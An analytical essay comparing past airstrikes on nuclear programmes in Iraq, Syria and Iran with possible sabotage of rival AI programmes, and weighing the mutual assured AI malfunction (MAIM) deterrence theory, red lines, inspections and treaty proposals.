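The bigger difference is political. The Allies could bomb Leuna 22 times because they were already fighting Germany, had largely defeated its air force and were advancing on the ground. Harrison concludes from such cases that economic warfare and combat usually strengthened each other, and that neither could replace the other. The German fuel shortage mattered so much because Allied armies were attacking at the time. A chip shortage in a country at peace would slow its AI programme, but there would be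 no attacking army to exploit it.

Russia and Ukraine were also already at war when they began to bomb each other's energy industries, as were Iran and the United States when Iran hit Amazon's data centres. These attackers had already accepted most of the risks of war, so another raid added relatively little risk. A government that bombed a rival's data centres in peacetime would take on those risks with the first strike. It would then have to keep bombing a country that was on alert and, if that country was the United States or China, armed with nuclear weapons. Attacks on nuclear sites are a closer precedent, since several took place outside any general war.

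## What attacks on nuclear programmes have achieved

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it bombed Iran's uranium-enrichment plants, and the United States joined in nine days later. In each case, Israel attacked a country that it was not then fighting and that did not yet have a nuclear weapon. Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme, Syria apparently gave up, and nobody outside Iran knows exactly what is left of its programme.

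A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a running reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which countries usually make in centrifuges. Attacks destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria and centrifuges in Iran.

### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq still had its scientists and a small amount of highly enriched uranium that France had delivered as fuel.

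Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister at the time, said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs". A later prime minister, Ehud Barak, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Defenders of the raid add that even a shorter delay would have been enough. Iraq had no bomb in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait, and the sanctions and inspections that followed ended its programme.

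The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the Osiraq reactor was unlikely to have given Iraq a bomb. It was an inefficient source of plutonium, though estimates of its output varied widely.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
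| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

Five kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb only with the most sophisticated design, so Iraq might have needed more. The CIA thought Iraq could alter the reactor to produce 10 kilograms a year, but that somebody would probably notice.

French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, were due to visit every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times and use far more fuel than research required. Reiter thinks Iraq would have been caught and that France, which supplied the fuel, would have stopped deliveries.

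Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on newer Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid on the Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak to gain experience it could use if it later acquired a better reactor outside international supervision. Reiter, however, reports that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. The two disagree about how serious Iraq was about building a bomb before the raid, but agree that it was more serious afterwards.

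### Iraq's secret programme

Three months after the raid, Saddam brought the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back from prison to work on the programme and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, about 17 times the staff and 25 times the money. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports a smaller, tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main research site.

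The raid was probably not the only reason for this growth. Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb, and he sped up the programme again after invading Kuwait in 1990. But the loss of the reactor led directly to the change of method. The Duelfer Report, by the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that the loss had compelled Iraq to enrich uranium in greater secrecy, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005). Iraq also stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraqi scientists worked elsewhere.

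Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, replies that enriching uranium turned out to be much harder for Iraq than making plutonium would have been, and that this is why it still had no bomb ten years later. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower and more difficult, and describes the programme as grossly inefficient. Reiter answers that the easier route was never really available, because of the inspectors and the French. He adds that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not yet worked out how to build the weapon itself, which would have delayed them whichever material they used.

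In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected enough uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated enough for two by 1995. Without the Gulf War, Iraq might have had enough uranium for a bomb 12 to 14 years after the raid. How much of that time was due to the raid depends on what Saddam would have done with a working Osirak under French supervision. The raid may have made little difference if he would soon have started a secret programme anyway, but it probably brought an Iraqi bomb closer if he would have been content for some years to train his scientists. Barak's figure of 15 years could be right only if Iraq could have made plutonium at Osirak quickly and without the French stopping it, which is the possibility with the weakest support.

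Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War ended Iraq's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that many American bombs missed Iraq's nuclear sites that year, and that some sites escaped because the United States did not know about them. Inspectors found and dismantled much of what remained after the war. When Israel attacked in 1981, it could not have planned for Saddam to invade Kuwait nine years later.

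### Why Syria did not rebuild

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the east of the country. The reactor had not yet begun operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more about them. No public evidence suggests that Syria ever tried to build another reactor, which makes al-Kibar the clearest success of the three cases.

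Braut-Hegghammer's brief offers a general explanation for such outcomes. A country at an early stage has to pay for almost everything again, and may struggle to find a foreign supplier willing to help. A country with an advanced programme already has the skills and factories, and powerful people who want the programme to continue. Syria was at an early stage and relied on North Korea for the reactor. After the raid, a second delivery would have been much harder to hide. Syria also denied that the building had been a reactor, so it could not easily seek sympathy for the loss or openly replace it.

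Syria made no known attempt to rebuild in the more than three years before its civil war began in 2011. The war made rebuilding even less likely, and Islamic State later captured the area around the site. Syria's leaders never explained why they didn't rebuild, but cost, fear of another raid and the lack of a supplier are all plausible reasons.

### Iran since June 2025

*The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, an October 2026 Reuters summary in The Straits Times, reports that the 12-day campaign of June 2025 destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz, one of three enrichment plants known to be operating. The other two, underground at Natanz and Fordow, were at least badly damaged, and most observers believe they are out of action. A fourth plant, at Isfahan, is thought to be in tunnels that appear to have largely survived. Israel also killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear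 scientists.

Officials gave widely different estimates of the delay. President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months, but a week later the Pentagon said one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years, while Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months. Some of this disagreement arose because officials were measuring different things. Restarting a few centrifuges, which might be enough to make a bomb, takes much less time than rebuilding an industry.

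The longer estimates look more accurate for the industry. In October 2026, 16 months after the attack, not even Israel claimed that Iran was enriching uranium. But Iran did not have those 16 months to recover undisturbed. In February 2026, about eight months after the attack, the United States and Israel again went to war with Iran and attacked several nuclear sites, even though Trump had called the programme obliterated. Preventing an Iranian bomb was one of his main stated aims in the war, according to *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

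The larger uncertainty is about the enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%, but reaching 60% takes roughly 99% of the work. The bombs destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, but much of the enriched uranium probably survived. In March 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the agency believed that a little over 200 kilograms remained in the tunnels at Isfahan, with some more at Natanz. By the IAEA's measure, 200 kilograms is enough for four or five weapons.

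American intelligence thinks Iran can still reach the uranium at Isfahan, and experts quoted in Ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026) believed in August that Iran could build a bomb in less than a year. That estimate is closer to a best case for Iran than a forecast, because Iran would have to dig out the uranium in view of satellites, get some centrifuges working and then make the weapon. So far Iran has been protecting the uranium, and sources familiar with American intelligence described significant upgrades to that protection, according to Al Bawaba's *Too deep even for Iran* (2026).

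### Losing sight of the programme

Before the attacks, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that Iran told the agency on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, and 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

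The Persian text of an IAEA report, printed in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes how the agency lost access. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June 2025. Days later Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November.

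A year later, inspectors had been back to the Bushehr nuclear power station but to none of the bombed sites. They could not verify the location of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium. The number of surviving centrifuges is also unknown, partly because the IAEA had already lost track of Iran's centrifuges after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018.

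The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States is threatening to attack. It may also see an advantage in keeping its enemies uncertain about where its uranium is, since inspectors who found it would reveal where to strike.

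Satellites show some of what Iran is building but not what it is for. Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* (2026) describes a large fortified site in a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz, where work began in December 2025. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security thinks it may be for missiles or other major weapons but cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Lebanon24's *تقرير إسرائيلي* relays an Israeli newspaper's claim that Iran's new leaders have given initial orders to resume work on a bomb. The claim is unconfirmed, and Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful.

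In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer warned that attacking a country as advanced as Iran could make it build a bomb sooner. By late November 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran had built one. But the warning is hard to test because the inspectors most likely to notice are no longer in Iran.

### What Fuhrmann and Kreps found

Three cases are too few to show when such attacks succeed. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) collected all the cases they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear sites in a country without nuclear weapons. For example, India planned a raid on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute.

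They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the other country before, when its government was highly autocratic and when the two had conflicting foreign policies. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. But Fuhrmann's later chapter describes governments that did worry about these consequences. India feared condemnation over Kahuta, and President George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb al-Kibar partly because he expected a severe backlash. This discrepancy may be because the data include plans as well as attacks, so a government that planned an attack but was then deterred would still count as having considered one.

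Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced the estimated effect of past conflict almost exactly, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. That rules out a mistake in this calculation, but the cases could still have been poorly chosen or misclassified.

In their second study, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, including the wartime raids on Vemork, delayed proliferation. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. Even the modest peacetime effect may overstate what future attacks would achieve, because governments that expected a raid to fail mostly did not attempt one, and those cases are missing from the results.

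The attacks that worked best came long before the target was close to a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox, because an early attack is also the hardest to justify under international law. Attacks on chip factories have the same problem, since they too gain the most time when the evidence to justify them is weakest.

Neither study offers much evidence about attacking a country that already has nuclear weapons. A few governments have considered it, as the Soviet Union did against China in 1969, but the only attack Fuhrmann lists is Iraq's in 1991, when it fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. A conflict between the United States and China over AI would meet all three conditions that make states consider force, but both countries have nuclear weapons.

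### Uranium and chips

Weapons-grade uranium is much harder to obtain than AI chips. No company sells it on the open market, and a country that loses its stock may need years to make more. A rich country that is free to buy Nvidia's chips can replace lost ones much faster, so destroying its installed chips would delay it less.

Iran could make its own centrifuges, but neither the United States nor China can make the EUV machines used in the most advanced chip factories. Losing such a factory would be more like Syria's loss of a reactor that it could not build without foreign help. China's chip factories also depend on foreign machines, though of older types. An attacker who strikes chip factories early therefore benefits from the scarcity of these machines, provided that foreign suppliers do not help the victim rebuild.

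Chips are also much harder to hide than uranium. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium would fit in a truck and can be stored in a tunnel for years without losing its usefulness. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's newer chips, in racks that hold 72 each and weigh about 1.4 tonnes, weigh roughly 1,900 tonnes in total. They need a large supply of power and cooling to run, and they fall behind newer chips within a few years. An attacker is more likely to find a rival's data centres than a few dozen containers of uranium.

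But an attacker would have to find many more data centres than nuclear sites. Israel needed to destroy only one main site each in Iraq and Syria. Iran had three operating enrichment plants, and after two campaigns by two of the world's strongest air forces it still has enough uranium for several bombs. Destroying most of a leading country's AI compute could mean hitting more than a hundred sites. The number of targets is probably the greatest military disadvantage in attacking an AI programme.

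### Thresholds and secrecy

Nuclear programmes have measurable thresholds. Before June 2025 the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of its most highly enriched uranium to the nearest hundred grams and say how many weapons it would make. Nobody can measure a rival's distance from superintelligence in this way, and the last steps towards it may be gradual or happen inside one laboratory.

Clear thresholds have mattered less in past decisions to attack than one might expect, though. Neither the Osirak nor the al-Kibar reactor had started running when it was bombed, and in 2025 the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated Iranian weapons programme. The attackers acted on what they thought the other government intended and how much time they thought was left. A government that bombed an AI programme would be making the same kind of judgement with worse measurements. It would also find it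 harder to tell afterwards how long it had delayed the rival, or when the rival had recovered.

Most AI development is commercial, so it is easier to watch than the nuclear work of Iraq and Syria, most of which was hidden. Companies announce new data centres, sell access to their models and publish test results. This openness would help an attacker with a first strike, but afterwards a government might take over the leading laboratories, stop releasing models and move its chips to unmarked buildings. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, so outsiders would then lose most of their information about the programme.

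Iraq's reaction also suggests that a raid could turn a commercial project into a national one. But Saddam's enormous budget increase started from a very small programme. Leading AI programmes are already so large, and chips so scarce, that no government could quickly multiply the effort by 25, which helps the attacker. A government could still centralise compute, so the leading project might gain even if the country's total effort hardly grew.

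### Knowledge that survives

Bombing has not removed nuclear expertise from the countries that had a lot of it. Iraq rebuilt its programme around the scientists it already had, and Iran had trained far more scientists than Israel killed. A bombed AI programme would also keep most of its expertise.

The difference between nuclear and AI programmes that most hurts an attacker applies only once training has finished, when the developer can copy the model to another site. A physicist who knows how to build a bomb still needs uranium for each one, but a developer with a copy elsewhere still has the finished model after the original data centre is destroyed.

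The closest nuclear equivalent to a checkpoint saved partway through training is Iran's 60% uranium, because the uranium preserves nearly all the work that went into enriching it. A laboratory can copy its checkpoints, but Iran could only move or bury its uranium, and the bombs probably destroyed some of it.

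## Whether the threat of attack deters

Syria and Iran went ahead with nuclear projects after Israel bombed one in Iraq, so fear of an attack did not stop them. But when a threat works, no attack follows, and historians may never learn that a government dropped a plan out of fear. The record of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often threats succeed. There is no such record for AI, and since March 2025 the debate has mostly been about one theory, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

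### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival could control it. The rival might use it to develop weapons that overcame other countries' nuclear deterrents, or might lose control of it and put everyone in danger. A government that believed this would try to disrupt the project before the rival finished it. All the leading powers would reason the same way, so none should try to race ahead, because each should expect sabotage if it did.

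"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible responses to a rival's AI programme in an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities, which could include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that climbs one step at a time gives its rival chances to back down, and a mild step may be enough.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that it is unclear whether this is a forecast of what states will do or advice on what they should do. A defender of MAIM who replied under their article conceded the point, and said the forecast is that states can cripple each other's AI projects and have an incentive to do so. This is a much weaker claim than that fear of sabotage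 already deters anyone.

MIRI asks why states don't already seem to be threatening or sabotaging each other's AI progress, apart from imposing export controls. Some sabotage may be secret, but more likely governments don't yet think they are about to lose. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND (a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government), observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

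MAIM's proponents think it needs supporting measures to stay stable. Besides remote data centres and limits on bunkers, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to particular projects, and to accept inspections. An AI system could do some of the inspections by examining a rival's code and reporting only whether it complied with the rules. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also propose continuing talks to clarify the red lines. They hope MAIM will prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

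### Where to draw the line

MIRI compares MAIM with seven conditions for deterrence, based partly on Mazarr's earlier work. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line. Others must be able to monitor that line, and the deterring state must be able to communicate it clearly. The deterring state must also seem able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened cost must exceed what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must weigh costs and benefits.

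Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at fully automated AI research, which he calls an intelligence recursion. He considers this the most credible path to superintelligence, so a rival pursuing superintelligence would find it hard to avoid crossing the line. MIRI objects that this is about as late as the line could be drawn. A laboratory might quickly move from AIs that write software, which everyone allows, to a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. That would leave time to attack, though a single strike on data centres at that stage would achieve little.

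A rival could also approach the line in steps too small to justify a war, which strategists call salami slicing. Suppose AIs do 60% of a laboratory's research in spring, 65% in summer and 70% in autumn. A foreign government that did not attack at 65% would have little reason to attack at 70%, or at any later step. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress have arguably begun, because coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. If so, the first steps have already been taken without any known attack.

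Drawing the line earlier, at the skills that make recursion possible, creates other difficulties. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, so the line would apply to ordinary commercial products. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and its abilities may grow after training as people build better tools around it.

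Defenders of MAIM answer that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but is probably more careful because it might happen. Both examples show that the trigger can be vague, but a government would easily notice a failed power grid or a foreign jet in its airspace, whereas it may not notice that a laboratory abroad has automated its research.

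Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail, a state can use an early act of sabotage to show its rival what it will not tolerate. This works only if the rival notices the sabotage and guesses the reason for it. Hidden sabotage, which is the least likely to start a war, is therefore the worst suited to this purpose.

### Watching a rival's researchers

To decide when to act, a government would need to know how much of a rival's research is done by AI and how capable its unreleased models are, neither of which satellites can show. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM depends on watching rivals' progress and that this is harder than its proponents admit. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI also makes the balance of power hard to judge. Governments can count planes and missiles, but assessments of AI are imprecise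 and often wrong, so two rivals could each believe they would win a war.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist this blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that inspections would let states enforce earlier red lines with more margin for error. That is a good reason to want inspections, but it doesn't explain how a state would get its rival to accept them in the first place.

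For now, spies may be able to find out much of what a rival's AI laboratories are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax and assume that intelligence agencies already exploit this. If the laboratories become more secure, rivals will know less about their work and may become more afraid of it. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects.

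That advice could make an attack unnecessary, because a state that can see into a laboratory well enough to know when to attack can probably also steal its best model. Wildeford and Delaney think theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry falls behind. The defender who replied to them says theft arguably counts as sabotage under MAIM, since it narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft is less useful to a country with few chips, which could run fewer copies of the stolen model and would struggle to improve it.

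### Why delay is a weak threat

MAIM is supposed to work mainly by denial, but MIRI doubts that even missiles could do more than slow a determined rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently, although it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while.

In the few war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, even physical strikes never halted AI development. Such games are a poor guide to deterrence, because players who have come to act out an AI race will probably race, and they lose nothing real when an attack succeeds.

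Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a simpler objection in their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives up its project because of a threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a threatened state might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

An equation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how much this matters. The equation describes a government that is considering a nuclear first strike, which would be worth launching only if the government valued success at more than

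(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π,

where I is the cost of the attempt, π the chance that it succeeds and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. The same equation can describe a government that is considering an AI project under threat of sabotage. Suppose it values superintelligence at 100 times the cost of the project. If failure costs it only the project (D = 0), the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1%. If failure also brings punishment worth 50 times the project's cost, the chance has to be above 34%.

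Denial alone would therefore deter only if it were almost certain to succeed, so MIRI expects states to add punishment by threatening targets unrelated to AI. That would make MAIM more dangerous, since strategists often consider punishment less stable than denial.

Governments don't decide by expected value alone. MIRI grants that a cautious government might refuse to risk an enormous investment, or a war, on a project that would probably fail, but notes that fear and ambition could lead a government to gamble. A government might also let private companies carry on because it worries that interfering would hurt its chance of winning.

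Whether the threat deters a government also depends on what its rival does. In a nuclear standoff, a government that waits is usually safe, because the enemy fears retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that in an AGI race the side that waits is either dominated by the winner or, if the winner loses control of its AI, ruined along with it. Under that assumption, a government will give up its own project only if it is confident that its rival's will not succeed either. MAIM therefore has to restrain both sides at once.

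Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that will race regardless of the consequences. The rival would have to spend money and time on protection, and might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke sabotage. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, others would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. These are real advantages, but most come from slowing or exposing a rival that the threat has failed to deter. Once the rival has protected its project, the next threat will also be weaker.

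### Would a state carry out the threat?

Threats of retaliation may in turn deter a state that threatens sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney say China would be taking an enormous risk if it attacked an American data centre, even with a cyberattack, because the 2018 US nuclear strategy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. But TechRadar quotes Stokes of CNAS as writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

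Hendrycks and Khoja cite American threats of this kind as proof that vague warnings can deter. If such a warning protects the power grid, it could also protect an AI project that Washington considers vital, and MAIM would then fail against the United States. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney calls protecting AI in this way plausible but destabilising.

Wildeford and Delaney also list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time and easy to trace. The victim can still retaliate, and its missiles would almost certainly get through. The weapons are very unlikely to escape human control, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks some of these features and may lack the rest.

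Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. A state would sabotage a project because the project was dangerous, so the state would not need to survive a first strike or know who had attacked it. They are right that this makes some of the seven features less important. But MAIM still needs red lines that states can recognise and attacks that succeed. The defender of MAIM agreed that poor visibility and doubts about whether attacks would work make it less stable than nuclear deterrence.

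Proponents of MAIM prefer to compare it with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. But years of threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, and the United States eventually carried them out against a country with no nuclear weapons. The campaign is therefore better evidence that a state may attack than that its threats will deter.

Mazarr sees little chance that either the United States or China could carry out the threat. He writes that neither can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack. Neither side could tell when the other was close to superintelligence, so each would watch the other with near-paranoia, and the RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

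Better computer security could make this worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. Without milder options, a worried government would have to choose between doing nothing and risking a nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think many of these complaints are really about the race to superintelligence, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could frighten a state into attacking even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a fair reply if governments would consider such attacks anyway. Otherwise, teaching them to treat a rival's research as a reason for war could create a new danger. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites MAIM as an example of hype about how AI will transform deterrence, which suggests that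 some security specialists are far from convinced.

The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja say that description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage in response would be self-defence. States currently regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials learn what is at stake, as happened with nuclear weapons.

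The response in China to Stokes's report in September 2026 fits that description. Global Times reminded readers that both countries are nuclear powers and warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or chip plants could be labelled a strategic threat. The newspaper does not speak formally for the government, but its editorial shows how a public American threat might sound in China.

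### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has put numbers on these doubts. He assumes that the United States leads and China threatens, and reduces MAIM to three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If both of these are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

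He doubts the first partly because many influential people in China are sceptical that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. He finds the logic of the second strong but thinks it would be psychologically and institutionally difficult for a government to begin such attacks, unless the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. He leans towards the third because Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China might offer to limit its own AI in return.

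Multiplying the three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252,

or about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the six-month delay is already part of the second premise. On his own figures, the chance that Chinese attacks cause such a delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25% is the chance that China attacks, causes the delay and gets its way.

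Delaney calls the premises largely independent, but multiplying his figures is valid even if the premises are closely connected, because each figure after the first is conditional on the premises before it. The connection matters when a reader changes one of the figures. Lowering the chance that the United States backs down to 30%, and changing nothing else, lowers the result to 13%. But China would probably expect the same resistance and be less willing to attack, as Delaney notes. If the chance of an effective Chinese attack then falls to 40%, the result is 8%. If the United States is instead 90% likely to back down and China, expecting this, is 80% likely to attack effectively, the result is 50%.

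The 60% for the second premise looks high. If new chips kept arriving on schedule, even losing 90% of American compute would delay a tenfold expansion by only about a month. A six-month delay would probably require repeated attacks or the loss of TSMC's factories. China could cause that loss by blockading Taiwan, but hardly by cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage.

Another omission has the opposite effect. Delaney mentions, but does not include in his 25%, the possibility that the United States never tries to race because it expects Chinese attacks. MAIM would then have succeeded completely, but the second premise would be false because China would not have attacked. His figure is therefore closer to an estimate of compellence, in which China attacks and the United States gives way, than of deterrence.

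He also leaves other countries out of the calculation. He thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't compete in AI. Russia has little AI to lose, so other states could not deter it by threatening to sabotage its data centres in return.

### Earlier red lines

MIRI proposes drawing the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute in data centres. The aim would be to keep anyone from developing the most advanced AI at all, instead of trying to stop it at the last moment. MIRI accepts that the world would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of AI.

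This would solve much of the observation problem. Chip factories and large data centres are easy to find, and a government can count them without knowing what researchers are doing. The threat would also be stronger, because early attacks on chip factories cause far more delay than later ones.

But the threat might be harder to believe. A state that finished a new chip factory would be years from superintelligence, and the chips might go into phones or hospital computers. A government that hesitates to attack when the danger is close would hesitate even more then. The United States and China also both crossed any plausible line of this kind long ago, so threatening either would again be compellence rather than deterrence, because the threat would have to make it give up something it already has.

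### Attack as the last resort behind a treaty

A treaty could make early red lines more believable, because the states that might cross them would have agreed to them first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, contains an article on "Protective Actions" against a state that tries to build superintelligence. Its notes describe military action, such as narrowly targeted airstrikes, as a last resort after all diplomacy has failed. Signatories would promise not to obstruct reasonable action by other members, and would review each action for abuse.

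Similar treaties often do not mention the use of force. The drafters included it openly because they consider the threat essential to the agreement. They also wanted it to restrain governments that wrongly believed superintelligence would benefit them. Such governments would not fear the technology, so they would need another reason to comply.

A treaty would help with most of MIRI's seven conditions. It would set out the red lines, inspectors could monitor them, and other members would support an attacker. The threat of attack might well be credible against a small country with one secret data centre.

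If the United States or China broke the treaty, however, the other members would face a nuclear power, possibly with more than a hundred sites. They would have better evidence of a violation than under MAIM, but not a much better way to stop it. The review might not restrain a powerful member either, since it would begin only after the data centre had been destroyed. A treaty between the great powers would therefore depend mainly on each of them continuing to believe that superintelligence is too dangerous to build.

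### Protection and reassurance instead of threats

Researchers at RAND prefer to make attacks less tempting. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each improves its intelligence-gathering, keeps up in AI and protects its data centres by hiding, dispersing and defending them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons. It draws on the Cold War, when the ability to survive a first strike and retaliate helped to keep the peace.

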